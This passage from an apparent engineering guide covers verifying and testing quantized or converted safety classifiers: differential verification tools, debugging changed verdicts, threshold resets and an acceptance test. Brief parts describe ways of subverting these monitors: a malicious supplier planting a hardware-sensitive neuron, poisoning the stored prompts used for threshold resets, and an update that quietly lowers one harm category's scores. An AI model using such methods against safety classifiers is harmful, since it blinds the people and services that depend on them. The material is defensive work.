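Suppose the next layer multiplies by 2.04 in the reference and 2.0 in the build. The first term lies in 2.0 × [−0.03, 0.01] = [−0.06, 0.02] and the second in −0.04 × [0, 0.83] = [−0.033, 0]. Their sum, the new difference, lies in about [−0.093, 0.02]. Over many layers, the bound can grow much faster than the actual error.

### Rounded weights

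*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced this layer-by-layer method for neural networks. If the bound is too wide, the tool splits the region in two along the input that seems to affect the difference most, then checks each half separately. In a smaller region, more ReLUs are either always on or always off, and the calculation is exact for those.

Paulsen and colleagues first tested ReluDiff and two verifiers designed for single networks on two copies of the same network. ReluDiff proved the copies equal in less than a second. The other two verifiers failed, though one ran for several hours.

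In tests of ReluDiff, the weights of 49 networks were rounded from 32 to 16 bits. Each network gave advice on avoiding aircraft collisions, recognized handwritten digits, or identified a phone user's activity. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 problems within the limit of 30 minutes each, and no other tool tested proved more than 413.

The largest network, a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons, was much harder to verify. When every pixel could change by up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, ReluDiff verified only 22 of 100 regions. It verified all 100 when three pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed.

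The allowed difference for the digit classifiers was 1, on scores that typically run from −10 to 10. That would be too loose for many safety classifiers. In the earlier traffic example, with 5% of messages per logit around the threshold, about 10% of messages are within 1 logit of the threshold, so the proof would not guarantee that their verdicts stay the same. The conversion errors in that example flipped only 0.4% of verdicts.

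*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) computes tighter bounds than ReluDiff. After a ReLU whose state is uncertain, ReluDiff often replaces a formula for the difference with two fixed numbers. NeuroDiff keeps a formula in terms of the inputs and gives some uncertain differences their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers. For a small network and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers, subtracting the output ranges bounded the difference to [−21.83, 21.12], ReluDiff to [−3.11, 2.56] and NeuroDiff to [−1.65, 1.18].

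NeuroDiff could also handle larger input regions for the biggest digit classifier. When 24 pixels could take any value, it verified 99 of 100 regions in an average of 79 seconds, while an improved version of ReluDiff verified one. But NeuroDiff's bound on the difference between the two versions' outputs still grew quickly with the size of the region. After a single pass through the network, the bound averaged 0.20 when each pixel could change by up to 3 levels and 1.30 when each could change by up to 8.

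### Rounded activations

An INT8 build usually rounds activations as well as weights. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff don't model activation rounding, but *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) does. In the paper's small example, the largest error was 0.044 with only the weights quantized and 0.067 with the activations quantized too.

QEBVerif first tracks the difference between the two networks through the layers, allowing for up to half a step of rounding error at each neuron. If that doesn't prove the bound, it writes both networks as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Those variables represent rounded values and choices such as whether a ReLU is on. With enough time, a solver either finds an input that violates the bound or proves that none exists.

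The next table shows how many of 150 problems the first stage proved for each digit classifier. Each problem allowed every pixel to change by up to 3 levels and set an error bound between 1 and 8.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Proved at 4 bits | Proved at 8 bits | Average time at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 79,500 | 88 | 136 | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 100 | 89,600 | 49 | 108 | 2.8 s |
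| 3 × 100 | 99,700 | 1 | 86 | 4.6 s |
| 2 × 512 | 669,700 | 35 | 128 | 21 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 1 | 27 | 274 s |

Depth seems to limit QEBVerif more than parameter count does. The network with two layers of 512 neurons has almost seven times as many parameters as the one with three layers of 100, but QEBVerif proved more of its problems. This is discouraging for verifying text classifiers, which often have a dozen layers or more.

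A build can be good even if the proof fails. At 8 bits, the largest network was 98.01% accurate, compared with 97.97% before quantization. The analysis may have been too coarse to prove some bounds that do hold.

Zhang and colleagues ran both stages on aircraft networks and on every digit classifier except the largest, quantized to 4 to 10 bits. The first stage alone proved 60% of the problems. Adding the solver, with a limit of one hour per problem, raised this to 86%. Giving the solver the difference bounds from the first stage raised it to 89%.

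### Agreement when the reference is confident

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) found that difference tracking doesn't help to prove ordinary Top-1 equivalence and, in their tests, slowed the proofs down. They then proposed δ-Top-1 equivalence.

Top-1 equivalence must hold even on inputs where the reference's top class leads by a tiny amount. Suppose a verifier has shown that conversion changes the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" by an amount in [−0.03, 0.01]. If the reference's lead is 0.01, the build's lead could be −0.02, so the verifier can't rule out a flip. If the proof only has to cover inputs where the reference's lead is at least 0.05, the build's lead is at least 0.02 and the proof succeeds.

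A minimum confidence provides this lead. If the reference assigns a class a probability of at least δ, that class's logit exceeds every other by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 the required lead is 2.2, and for δ = 0.99 it is 4.6. With two classes, this condition describes exactly the inputs with a probability of at least δ. With ten classes, it also admits some inputs on which the reference is less confident. At δ = 0.9, the top probability could be as low as 0.5, because the nine other classes could each trail by 2.2. The proof is still valid but harder, because it has to cover these extra inputs.

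VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, describes possible values with *zonotopes*. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. If two neurons depend on the same number, the zonotope captures how their values vary together, which ordinary intervals can't do. VeryDiff uses one zonotope for each network's values and another for the difference between them.

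The tests of confidence-based equivalence used networks that classify jets of particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The second network in each pair was a pruned version of the first, with some connections removed, so these results don't measure quantization. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases, and α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, did so in 18. On the cases both proved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

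Some of these guarantees cover very little. For three networks, both tools proved agreement only at a confidence threshold of δ = 0.9999999, a lead of about 16 logits. Anyone who reports such a proof should also report what share of real traffic has that much confidence.

Later work has put the same methods to other uses. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies them to changes in a network's input. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks whose activation functions have been replaced with polynomials so that they can run on encrypted data. A similar method might bound the effect of the approximate functions that ONNX Runtime can substitute on GPUs. *SimCert* (2026) also tracks differences between original and compressed networks, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

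### Why exact proofs are hard

Teuber and colleagues proved that finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different classes is NP-complete. Anyone can check whether the networks disagree on a given input by running both, but no known method always finds such an input quickly. The difficulty comes from ReLUs that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Fifty such ReLUs allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and in the worst case a solver may have to examine a large share of them.

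Quantization adds to the problem because it turns the two straight lines of a ReLU into a staircase, with up to 256 steps in an 8-bit version. Methods that rely on straight lines become very slow when they have to treat each step separately.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard for properties written in a logic of bit strings. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. Most computer scientists expect such problems to be harder than NP-complete ones.

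The result is less relevant to ordinary INT8 builds than it seems. Henzinger and colleagues point out that their logic can express more than the usual comparisons between outputs, and their proof uses numbers whose bit length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In a build with 8-bit weights and 32-bit totals, one can check a proposed disagreement by running each network once, so deciding whether a disagreement exists is still in NP.

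In practice, exact methods can leave cases undecided even for small networks. Henzinger and colleagues tested whether a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters kept the correct label when the pixels changed slightly. Their method settled all 99 cases for the smallest changes they tried, but only 54 of 97 for the largest. An earlier method settled one of those 97.

### Modelling the rounding that frameworks use

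A proof about a quantized network has to use the same rounding rule as the build. QEBVerif assumes a simplified rule with a zero point of 0 and scales that are powers of two. PyTorch and TensorFlow allow other zero points and arbitrary scales.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, present EQV, which models this more general rule. For each neuron, EQV represents the following steps:

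1. Subtract the zero points from the integer weights and inputs, multiply them in pairs and add up the products.
2. Multiply the total by (weight scale × input scale) / output scale, then add the bias and the output's zero point.
3. Round to a whole number.
4. Clip to the allowed range, such as 0 to 255.
5. Apply the ReLU by replacing anything below the output's zero point with the zero point.

An integer program can't contain a rounding function, so EQV replaces it with two inequalities, r − v ≤ 0.5 and v − r < 0.5, where v is the value before rounding and r is a whole number. For v = 12.48, the only solution is r = 12.

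For v = 12.5, the inequalities give 13. PyTorch's rounding function gives 12, because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. Exact halves should be rare with arbitrary scales, but the mismatch shows that someone has to compare a verifier's model with the build down to details like rounding.

Huang and colleagues tested EQV on digit classifiers that they had quantized with PyTorch's default static method. The largest had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. EQV had 30 minutes for each of 100 images. It proved that the label stayed correct for 88 of them when each pixel could change by 4 levels. At 8 levels it proved this for 16 images and left 82 unresolved, and at 16 levels it proved it for none.

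EQV verifies only the quantized network, and Huang and colleagues leave the comparison with the original to future work. If EQV proves that the quantized network gives one label throughout a region of inputs, and another verifier proves that the original gives the same label there, the two networks agree on that region. But this works only for regions that aren't near either network's decision boundary, where labels are least likely to flip.

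### What the proof leaves out

Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. ReluDiff, for example, accounts for rounding the weights to 16 bits, but not for the rounding after each multiplication and addition on a 16-bit processor.

This gap can invalidate a guarantee. Henzinger and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard took a network that a verifier had proved robust and found altered inputs that fooled its floating-point version.

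Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact result, and *practically sound* if they always contain the result the deployed program computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of floating-point operations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested reached wrong conclusions about these networks.

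The earlier FP16 sum shows how such a network could work. Adding 2048, 1 and 1 gives 2050 in one order and 2048 in another. A neuron that computes ReLU(2050 − sum) outputs 0 in exact arithmetic, but 2 in the order that gives 2048. If the next layer gives that neuron a large weight, the verdict can depend on the hardware. A classifier is unlikely to contain such a neuron by accident, but a malicious supplier could add one.

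There are several possible responses, but none closes the gap completely:

- **Round the bounds outward.** ReluDiff rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that its own arithmetic can't make a bound too narrow. This protects the calculation inside the verifier. Szász and colleagues prove that it doesn't make the bounds valid for the deployed program.
- **Allow for rounding in the deployed program.** For a sum of n products, the error in any order is at most about n × u × (the sum of the products' absolute values), where u is half the step just above 1. If a layer adds 1,024 products whose absolute values total 50, this is about 0.003 in FP32. If the hardware also adds in FP16, it is about 25, which is too large to be useful. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation in general.
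- **Verify the integer arithmetic.** A method like EQV avoids errors from the order of addition, but not the differences in rescaling that Chen and Shin found between kernels.
- **State the limit and test across it.** *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves properties of small parts of transformers in exact arithmetic, and notes that the proofs don't cover PyTorch's floating-point execution bit for bit. It adds tests to check that the exported model matches the PyTorch one.

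A proof can also miss converter faults. With the `grid_sample` fault described earlier, a verifier that reads the model file would analyse the interpolation the model specifies, not the one the compiled program uses. Its proof could be correct and still not apply to the build. The team has to run the compiled program on real inputs and compare its outputs with those of the verifier's model.

Each proof also applies to only one set of weights, scales and zero points. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) distinguishes certifying one fixed network from certifying every network that a family of quantization settings could produce. Repeating range calibration produces a new network, which needs its own proof.

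### Text and transformers

Sensor noise and mild compression make small changes to an image's pixels, so a region of small pixel changes includes images a classifier could receive. Text has no equivalent region, because a text classifier turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding, and a small region around one embedding usually contains no other token's embedding. A proof about that region therefore covers the original message and many points that no message can produce.

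Replacing a word usually moves the input much further. A region large enough to contain both words also contains everything between them, which makes the bounds very wide. A misspelling can also change the number of tokens, and a neighbourhood of a fixed-length input contains only inputs of that length.

For small sets of edits, exhaustive testing is a better option. A message of 100 lower-case letters has 2,500 variants with one letter replaced. Running both models on all of them shows whether their decisions agree on those variants, and also tests the tokenizer and the compiled program. The result holds as long as the build always gives the same output for the same input. With three replacements there are about 2.5 billion variants, so the method soon becomes impractical.

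Transformers are also harder to analyse than the networks above. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that the dot products in self-attention are a major obstacle, because loose bounds on them lead to frequent false alarms. Self-attention computes how strongly each token influences the others. It multiplies two lists of numbers that both depend on the input, so conversion can introduce errors into both.

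Suppose each list has 64 numbers of size at most 10, and conversion changes each number by at most 0.01. Each product can then be wrong by about 0.2, and the sum of 64 products by 12.8. Transformers usually divide this sum by √64 = 8, which reduces the possible error to 1.6. The next step exponentiates the result, so one token's influence could change by a factor of about 5 relative to another token that has no error. Real errors mostly cancel, but a verifier has to use the worst case unless it can prove the cancellation. The same problem recurs in every layer.

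Liu, Zhang and Zhao tightened the bounds for most of the problems they tested. Their method analyses a single transformer, not the difference between two. None of the work described here proves that a full-size text classifier agrees with its quantized build.

### Proofs about the classification head

An engineer can still prove something about the *classification head*, the small final part that turns the encoder's output into a score. Suppose the encoder produces 768 numbers and ends with a tanh function, as BERT's usually does, so that each number lies between −1 and 1. The head multiplies them by 768 weights and adds the results. If quantization uses a scale of 0.001, it changes each weight by at most 0.0005, provided that it clips none. The logit can then change by at most

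768 × 0.0005 × 1 = 0.38.

This bound holds for every possible text, because it depends only on the range of tanh. It is pessimistic, since independent rounding errors would mostly cancel and typically add up to less than 0.01 logit. The engineer can get a tighter guarantee by adding up the absolute values of the 768 weights' actual rounding errors.

The calculation assumes that the encoder's output stays the same. If conversion also changes the encoder, its errors pass through the head. Suppose each of the 768 numbers in the encoder's output changes by at most 0.01 and the head's weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. This adds at most 768 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.38 logit, which brings the maximum total to about 0.77.

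The weak point is the assumption that the encoder's error never exceeds 0.01. The engineer can measure the error on test messages, but a different message may produce a larger one. The proof about the head therefore shows only that a message with a margin above 0.77 logits keeps its verdict if the encoder's error on that message is at most 0.01.

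## Finding the cause of changed verdicts and repairing it

When a converted build changes too many verdicts, the engineer needs to know which step caused the changes before choosing a repair. Keeping a layer at higher precision won't help if the phone app resizes pictures differently, and better range-calibration data won't fix a faulty operator.

### The order of checks

To find the step, the engineer can take the inputs that flipped, add about as many that didn't, and follow both groups through the conversion:

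1. **Compare the preprocessed inputs.** Token numbers should be identical and pixel values nearly so. NVIDIA also lists this check before any look inside the network.
2. **Run the unquantized export with graph optimizations off.** Flips here point to the exporter or to a precision default such as TF32.
3. **Turn the optimizations on.** New flips come from an optimization that is faulty or only approximate.
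4. **Run the quantized build.** Flips that appear only now come from rounding, clipping, overflow or a fault in the quantized operators.
5. **Compare layer outputs** between the last version that worked and the first that didn't.

Someone who has only the final build can work backwards from it, starting by restoring full precision. In the forum thread *Onnx output differs largely to TRT engine output*, the outputs of an FP16 TensorRT build differed from ONNX Runtime's by up to about 4.6, and the person who replied suggested trying FP32 first. If the FP32 build gives the right answers, the reduced precision caused the problem.

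ONNX Runtime can combine steps 3 and 4, because its quantization tool also optimizes the graph by default. ONNX Runtime's developers advise against this default and recommend optimizing first and saving the result, which gives the engineer an unquantized version of the same graph to compare with. However, their optimizer can't write files larger than 2 GB, so this doesn't work for many guard models.

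If two TensorRT builds of the same file change the verdicts on different inputs, the builder may have picked a faulty *tactic*, NVIDIA's word for one implementation of a layer. NVIDIA's debugging tool, Polygraphy, has a command for finding such tactics. According to NVIDIA's *Improving Model Accuracy*, the engineer can then edit the builder's record of timings so that the builder picks a different tactic.

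### What the pattern of flips suggests

A plot of the build's logits against the reference's often narrows the search before anyone compares layers.

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All scores moved by about the same amount | Changed prompt template, error in the last layer, probabilities normalized over different tokens | The template and the classification head |
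| Small errors both ways, flips only near the threshold | Ordinary rounding | Whether a milder format has smaller errors |
| Flips at large margins | Converter fault, clipping, overflow, wrong preprocessing | Layer outputs for those inputs |
| Flips mostly in one language | Different tokenizer, or no such texts in the range-calibration sample | Token numbers, then the recorded ranges |
| Flips mostly in one category of harm | Category missing from the template, outputs in the wrong order, wrong threshold | The scores for every category |
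| Flips only with long texts or mixed batches | Truncation, padding or masks | The same texts in a batch of one |

These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it. The interpolation fault in Torch-TensorRT changed only 52 of 10,000 predictions, so someone looking only at the flip count could mistake it for rounding. Errors much larger than the number format should produce would reveal the fault. Conversely, Hu and colleagues found flips at very large margins in 8-bit builds but did not identify a converter fault.

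A group can also have more flips without having larger errors. If French messages are twice as likely as English ones to score near the threshold, their verdicts will flip about twice as often even if conversion causes equally large score errors in both languages. The engineer should therefore compare the average score error in each group before looking for a fault specific to French.

### Tools that compare layers

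Polygraphy runs the same inputs through ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, with every intermediate tensor marked as an output, and reports the tensors that differ by more than a set tolerance. It can also check for NaNs and infinities. In a January 2026 log posted in the thread *Inference Discrepancy Between TensorRT 10.13.2 (Thor) and 8.6.2 (Orin)*, the comparison failed with NaN values for an output named "scores".

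Marking a tensor as an output can prevent TensorRT from merging the operations around it, which changes the build under test. NVIDIA therefore tells engineers to confirm that the error persists with all tensors marked. If it disappears, a merged operation is a likely cause.

Polygraphy can shrink a large model by removing parts of its graph as long as the error remains. The user who started the thread *Onnx vs tensorrt different inference result* reduced a failing model this way to a 62 KB file, small enough to attach easily to a bug report, and found a mismatch at the output of an addition.

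After quantization to INT8, nearly every layer differs from the original, so the first mismatch means little and the engineer looks for layers where the error jumps. ONNX Runtime's tool pairs each weight tensor with its quantized counterpart. It then modifies both models to save all their activations, runs them on the same inputs and pairs the activations. The engineer chooses how to measure the differences.

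Google's *Quantization Debugger* describes a LiteRT tool that calculates error measures for each layer. One useful figure is the root-mean-square error divided by the quantization scale. If a layer only rounds, its errors are spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289 steps. A much larger ratio suggests clipping or some other problem, and Google's example treats layers above 0.7 as suspect.

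A layer can have a low ratio and still lose nearly all its information. Suppose one extreme value stretches the layer's range to −1,000 to 1,000, so that each 8-bit step is about 7.8. If the other values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they all round to 0, yet the ratio is only about 0.07. Google's example also plots the width of each layer's range, which would expose this problem.

By default, the debugger gives the original and quantized versions of a layer the same input, taken from the preceding quantized layer, so it measures the error that this layer adds. In whole-model mode, the two networks run separately, so it measures how errors build up across layers. If a layer has a large error in whole-model mode but a small one in the default mode, most of its error comes from earlier layers, and restoring that layer to floating point would do little to reduce it.

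The debugger accepts custom measures, so a safety team can have it count changed verdicts at the service's threshold. The team should also run it on the inputs whose verdicts changed, since the sample used to calibrate ranges may not contain the kind of message that causes these changes.

### Automatic localization and repair

FetaFix, a tool by Louloudakis and colleagues, tries to repair conversions between training frameworks automatically. It starts with the preprocessing and ends with the layers, which it ranks by how much their activations differ between the original and converted models. It then applies repairs, such as copying the original's parameters into the converted model, and checks whether the two models' labels now agree.

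FetaFix fixed 462 of the 755 potential faults it found. Of 15 faulty conversions, it fully repaired 12 and improved two. All the converted models were image classifiers, and the tool was built to repair faults, not the deliberate rounding of quantization. Members of the group that built FetaFix had earlier traced a loss of accuracy in a conversion from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite to small errors that the converter had introduced into the weights. Their repair eliminated the loss.

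Repair is simpler when the fault is in an optimization. DiTOX, by Louloudakis and Rajan, traced faults to 9 of the ONNX Optimizer's 47 passes and to its shared code. The optimizer lets users choose which passes to run, so an engineer can leave out the faulty one and keep the rest. If no single pass causes the error, two may be interacting, and removing passes one at a time from the full set can identify the pair.

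### Repairs and their costs

**Fixing the conversion itself** is the best repair when possible, because it removes the error without slowing the model. In the mobile-app faults that Chen and colleagues studied, developers solved 15.6% of conversion problems by correcting or changing their calls to the converter. They solved another 13.6% by changing the original model, mostly to avoid shape errors and unsupported operations. Rewriting an operation in an equivalent form can work well, as it did for the attention fault that Li and colleagues reproduced. The rewritten model is no longer exactly the reference model, so the engineer has to compare the two before converting again.

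**Turning off an optimization** costs some speed. The loss may be negligible for one pass and large if the engineer disables all of them.

**Keeping sensitive layers at higher precision** makes the build larger and slower. In Google's example, leaving about 10 of a small image network's 111 layers in floating point notably improved accuracy, though it stayed below the original's. That test used only 100 images, the same ones used to set the quantization ranges. On chips that handle only integers, data must go to the main processor and back for each floating-point layer, which can cancel much of the speed gain.

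Polygraphy can search for the layers that need to run in FP32. The version in NVIDIA's *TensorRT 7.2.1.6* saves correct outputs from ONNX Runtime, then moves layers to FP32 until the build's outputs match them. It can try layers in order or start with those where the error grows most. This works best when a few layers cause most of the error. Rane found no single type of operator that explained most flips, so a team may have to keep a large part of the network in FP32.

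**Better range-calibration data** adds no computation when the model runs. The sample should include harmful inputs and every language and category that the service covers. ONNX Runtime can use the full range of the sample or cut off the extremes. Suppose most activations stay below 10 but a few threats produce 40. Covering the full range makes the quantization steps four times as large for ordinary messages, while cutting it off at 10 clips the values that distinguish the threats. The engineer should try both methods and count the missed-harm flips.

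**A milder format** gives up some of the savings. BF16 avoids most FP16 overflows but rounds more coarsely, so it can add flips near the threshold. On older x86 processors, where sums of 8-bit products can exceed the 16-bit limit of 32,767, ONNX Runtime's "reduce range" option stores weights in 7 bits. This keeps the largest sum to 2 × 255 × 63 = 32,130 but makes the weight steps twice as wide. Giving each channel its own scale can help when weight ranges are large, but on those processors it generally requires the 7-bit option too.

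**Retraining with quantization in the loop** takes the most work of any repair and is the hardest to check. It can recover accuracy while keeping every layer in integers, which is why Google suggests it for integer-only chips. But it changes the weights, so the team has to repeat the safety evaluation.

### Sending borderline scores to the reference model

A team can also leave the build as it is and use the reference model to decide close cases. The build scores every message. If the score is within a chosen band around the threshold, the service runs the reference model on that message and uses its verdict.

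The earlier example, with 5% of messages per logit around the threshold and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 logit, shows what this achieves. A flip now survives only if the error carries the score across the threshold and out of the other side of the band. For a band of w logits on each side, the remaining flip rate is the density times the average amount by which |e| exceeds w, counting smaller errors as zero. For 10 million messages:

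| Band | Messages referred | Flips remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40,000 |
| ±0.1 logit | 100,000 | 8,300 |
| ±0.2 logit | 200,000 | 850 |
| ±0.3 logit | 300,000 | 40 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the ±0.2 band covers scores from about 0.88 to 0.917. If the reference costs four times as much to run as the build, rerunning 2% of messages on it raises the average cost per message from 1 to 1 + 0.02 × 4 = 1.08, compared with 4 for running the reference on everything. This removes 98% of the flips and keeps nearly all the savings.

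A team that cares mainly about missed harm can refer only messages just below the threshold. Referring those within 0.2 logit of it halves the referrals, to 100,000, and leaves about 425 of the 20,000 flips from flagged to passed. The 20,000 flips from passed to flagged remain.

The share of messages referred depends on the threshold. Where the density is 0.2 per logit instead of 0.05, the ±0.2 band contains 8% of messages. Referral also doesn't correct flips at large margins, and real errors may have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the team should choose the band from errors measured near the threshold. If the converted classifier runs on a phone, the reference usually has to run on a server. Referred messages then leave the device, which the conversion may have been meant to avoid, and the service needs another rule for when the phone is offline.

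### Resetting the threshold

If conversion lowers every score by the same amount, lowering the threshold by that amount restores every verdict. It can't repair a build that ranks messages differently. In this invented example, the reference flags messages with a logit of at least 1.0:

| Message | Reference | Build A | Build B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Harmful 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
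| Harmful 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Harmless 3 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.4 |

At the old threshold, both builds miss the third harmful message. Build A lowers every score by 0.6, so a threshold of 0.4 restores the reference's verdicts. Build B now scores the third harmful message below the first harmless one. A threshold of 0.3 or less would catch it, but would also flag the harmless message, which scores 0.8.

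Most builds combine a shift with random errors. Suppose the errors in the 10-million-message example average −0.1 logit, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the old threshold, about 54,000 messages go from flagged to passed and 4,000 go from passed to flagged. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 leaves about 20,000 changes in each direction. This reduces the total number of changed verdicts only from 58,000 to 40,000, but it cuts the number of originally flagged messages that now pass from 54,000 to 20,000.

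The team can choose the new threshold by running both models on the same unlabelled messages and picking the value at which the build flags the same share of them as the reference does. If missed harm matters more than false alarms, the team can set the threshold a little lower and accept the extra flags.

The team needs to check the result on fresh data because it chose the threshold to fit the messages it had. For example, if it wants to flag 1% of harmless messages, it might set the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 of them. This flags 1% of those messages, but the true rate on new ones could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Using 5,000 harmless messages to set the threshold narrows the range to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

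A threshold that is right overall can be wrong for one group. Suppose English scores fall by 0.5 logit and German scores rise by 0.3. If a team that looks mainly at English lowers the threshold by 0.5, German scores end up 0.8 logit higher relative to the threshold than they were before conversion. If about 5% of German messages fall within each logit near the threshold, the reset increases the excess share of German messages flagged from 1.5 percentage points to 4. Separate thresholds for each language would solve this, but each needs its own data, and the service has to identify the language correctly. Score shifts can be checked by category of harm in the same way as by language.

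### Evidence that old thresholds can fail

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested *probes*, small linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with another public version without changing the probe or threshold.

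The study tested updates that changed the language models' weights through further training or new releases, but it did not test quantization. Its closest test to a conversion was a control that ran the same model on two types of GPU. The activations were bit-identical in only one of 17 layers, yet the share of harmless prompts flagged changed by less than 0.3% in relative terms. According to Shire and Kim, an earlier benchmark by Duan covered quantization but didn't report the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

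A threshold can fail while the ranking stays almost intact, and this finding carries over to conversion. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC, here the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, fell by only 0.0058. In another case, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. A team that checks only the AUROC of a converted build could miss failures like these.

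The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the first phase of the study. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine and at least halved in one. Most first-phase comparisons were between base models and their chat versions, a much bigger change than a conversion normally makes, so these counts are weak evidence of how often quantization would cause the same failure.

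Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase, but it didn't always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 71.3% of harmful prompts before the update and 62.6% after the reset. A team that resets a threshold to fix false alarms therefore has to measure separately how many harmful prompts the probe misses.

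The stored prompts also need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. A 1% target allows ten prompts to score at or above the threshold. The ten harmful prompts used up that allowance, so the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt.

Shire and Kim also tried using live traffic, adjusting the threshold to keep the share of all traffic flagged constant across the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% in the meantime, this method raised the threshold, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%. A conversion team avoids this problem by scoring the same messages with both models.

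Shire and Kim also give a reason to check each category of harm separately. They simulated an attack in which someone who controlled the update lowered the scores for one category. In three of five attempts, the change did not show up in either the AUROC or the estimated false-alarm rate. After seeing these results, they added a test on labelled harmful prompts from each category, and it detected all three.

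## A complete acceptance test for a converted classifier

A repaired build is a new build, so the team still has to decide whether it can replace the reference. It does this with an acceptance test, whose pass conditions it writes down in advance. The build has to pass every step, because a good result in one doesn't offset a failure in another. In the table, the *upper bound* is the 95% upper confidence limit on a flip rate, and the *limit* is the highest upper bound the team will accept.

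| Step | Pass condition | What it catches that other steps miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pin the reference and the build | Hashes, versions and settings logged at run time match the written record. | A comparison with the wrong model, or a run on the wrong hardware |
| 2. Control runs | A rerun of the reference gives identical logits, and the noise floor is well below the limits. | Flips that conversion didn't cause |
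| 3. Unquantized export | No flips in FP32, or no more than the noise floor in 16 bits. | Converter faults that quantization errors would hide |
| 4. Natural inputs | On random traffic, the upper bound on false-alarm flips is within its limit. | Flips among clear, ordinary messages |
| 5. Harmful inputs by category and language | The upper bound on missed-harm flips is within its limit, overall and in every group. | Missed harm, which is too rare in random traffic to measure |
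| 6. Borderline probe set | The number of flips is no higher than a count derived from the other limits. | Small differences between builds that both pass steps 4 and 5 |
| 7. Adversarial set | Missed-harm flips on altered inputs are within their limit, and testers find the build no easier to evade than the reference. | Losses on inputs that someone changed to get through |
| 8. Invalid outputs | Their share is within its limit, and deliberately broken outputs trigger the intended rule. | NaN scores, parser errors and an untested fallback rule |
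| 9. Load and real batch sizes | Replayed messages get the same verdicts at peak load as offline. | Timeouts, and verdicts that depend on the rest of the batch |
| 10. Release file on all target hardware | The file loads on every type of device, and flips stay within the limits on each. | Files that don't load, and kernels that round differently |

The hardware is part of the converted build, so steps 4 to 9 should run on the type of machine or phone that will serve most users. Step 10 repeats the comparison on the other types, using the file that users will receive. Rane found that LiteRT's dynamic INT8 recipe exported DistilBERT without an error, but the runtime couldn't load the file because the zero point of its embedding table wasn't zero. If an app passes every message when its classifier fails to load, users of that build get no protection from the classifier.

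In step 3, an invalid ONNX file may still load because, according to ONNX's documentation, loading a model does not run the format checker. The tester has to call the checker separately. The checker can't detect an operator that is valid but wrong, so the comparison with the reference is still necessary.

A sound build may never produce an invalid output during the test, so in step 8 the tester sends a NaN, an empty string and a sentence without a verdict directly to the code that reads the model's output, and checks what the service does with each.

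In step 9, the tester mixes the harmful messages from step 5 into recorded traffic and replays the mix at the peak rate with the production batching settings. Under that load, requests may time out or the service may switch to a smaller backup model, neither of which would happen on a lightly loaded test machine.

The probe set takes only a few hundred runs. A team with several candidate builds can start with it and drop the worst ones.

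### Choosing limits before seeing results

The limits should depend on how many people the changed verdicts would affect, and how badly. For example, if a service receives 1 million messages a day and 1% are harmful, it receives 10,000 harmful messages a day. If the operator accepts that the converted classifier will miss at most 30 a day that the reference would have stopped, the limit on the missed-harm flip rate is 30 / 10,000 = 0.3%.

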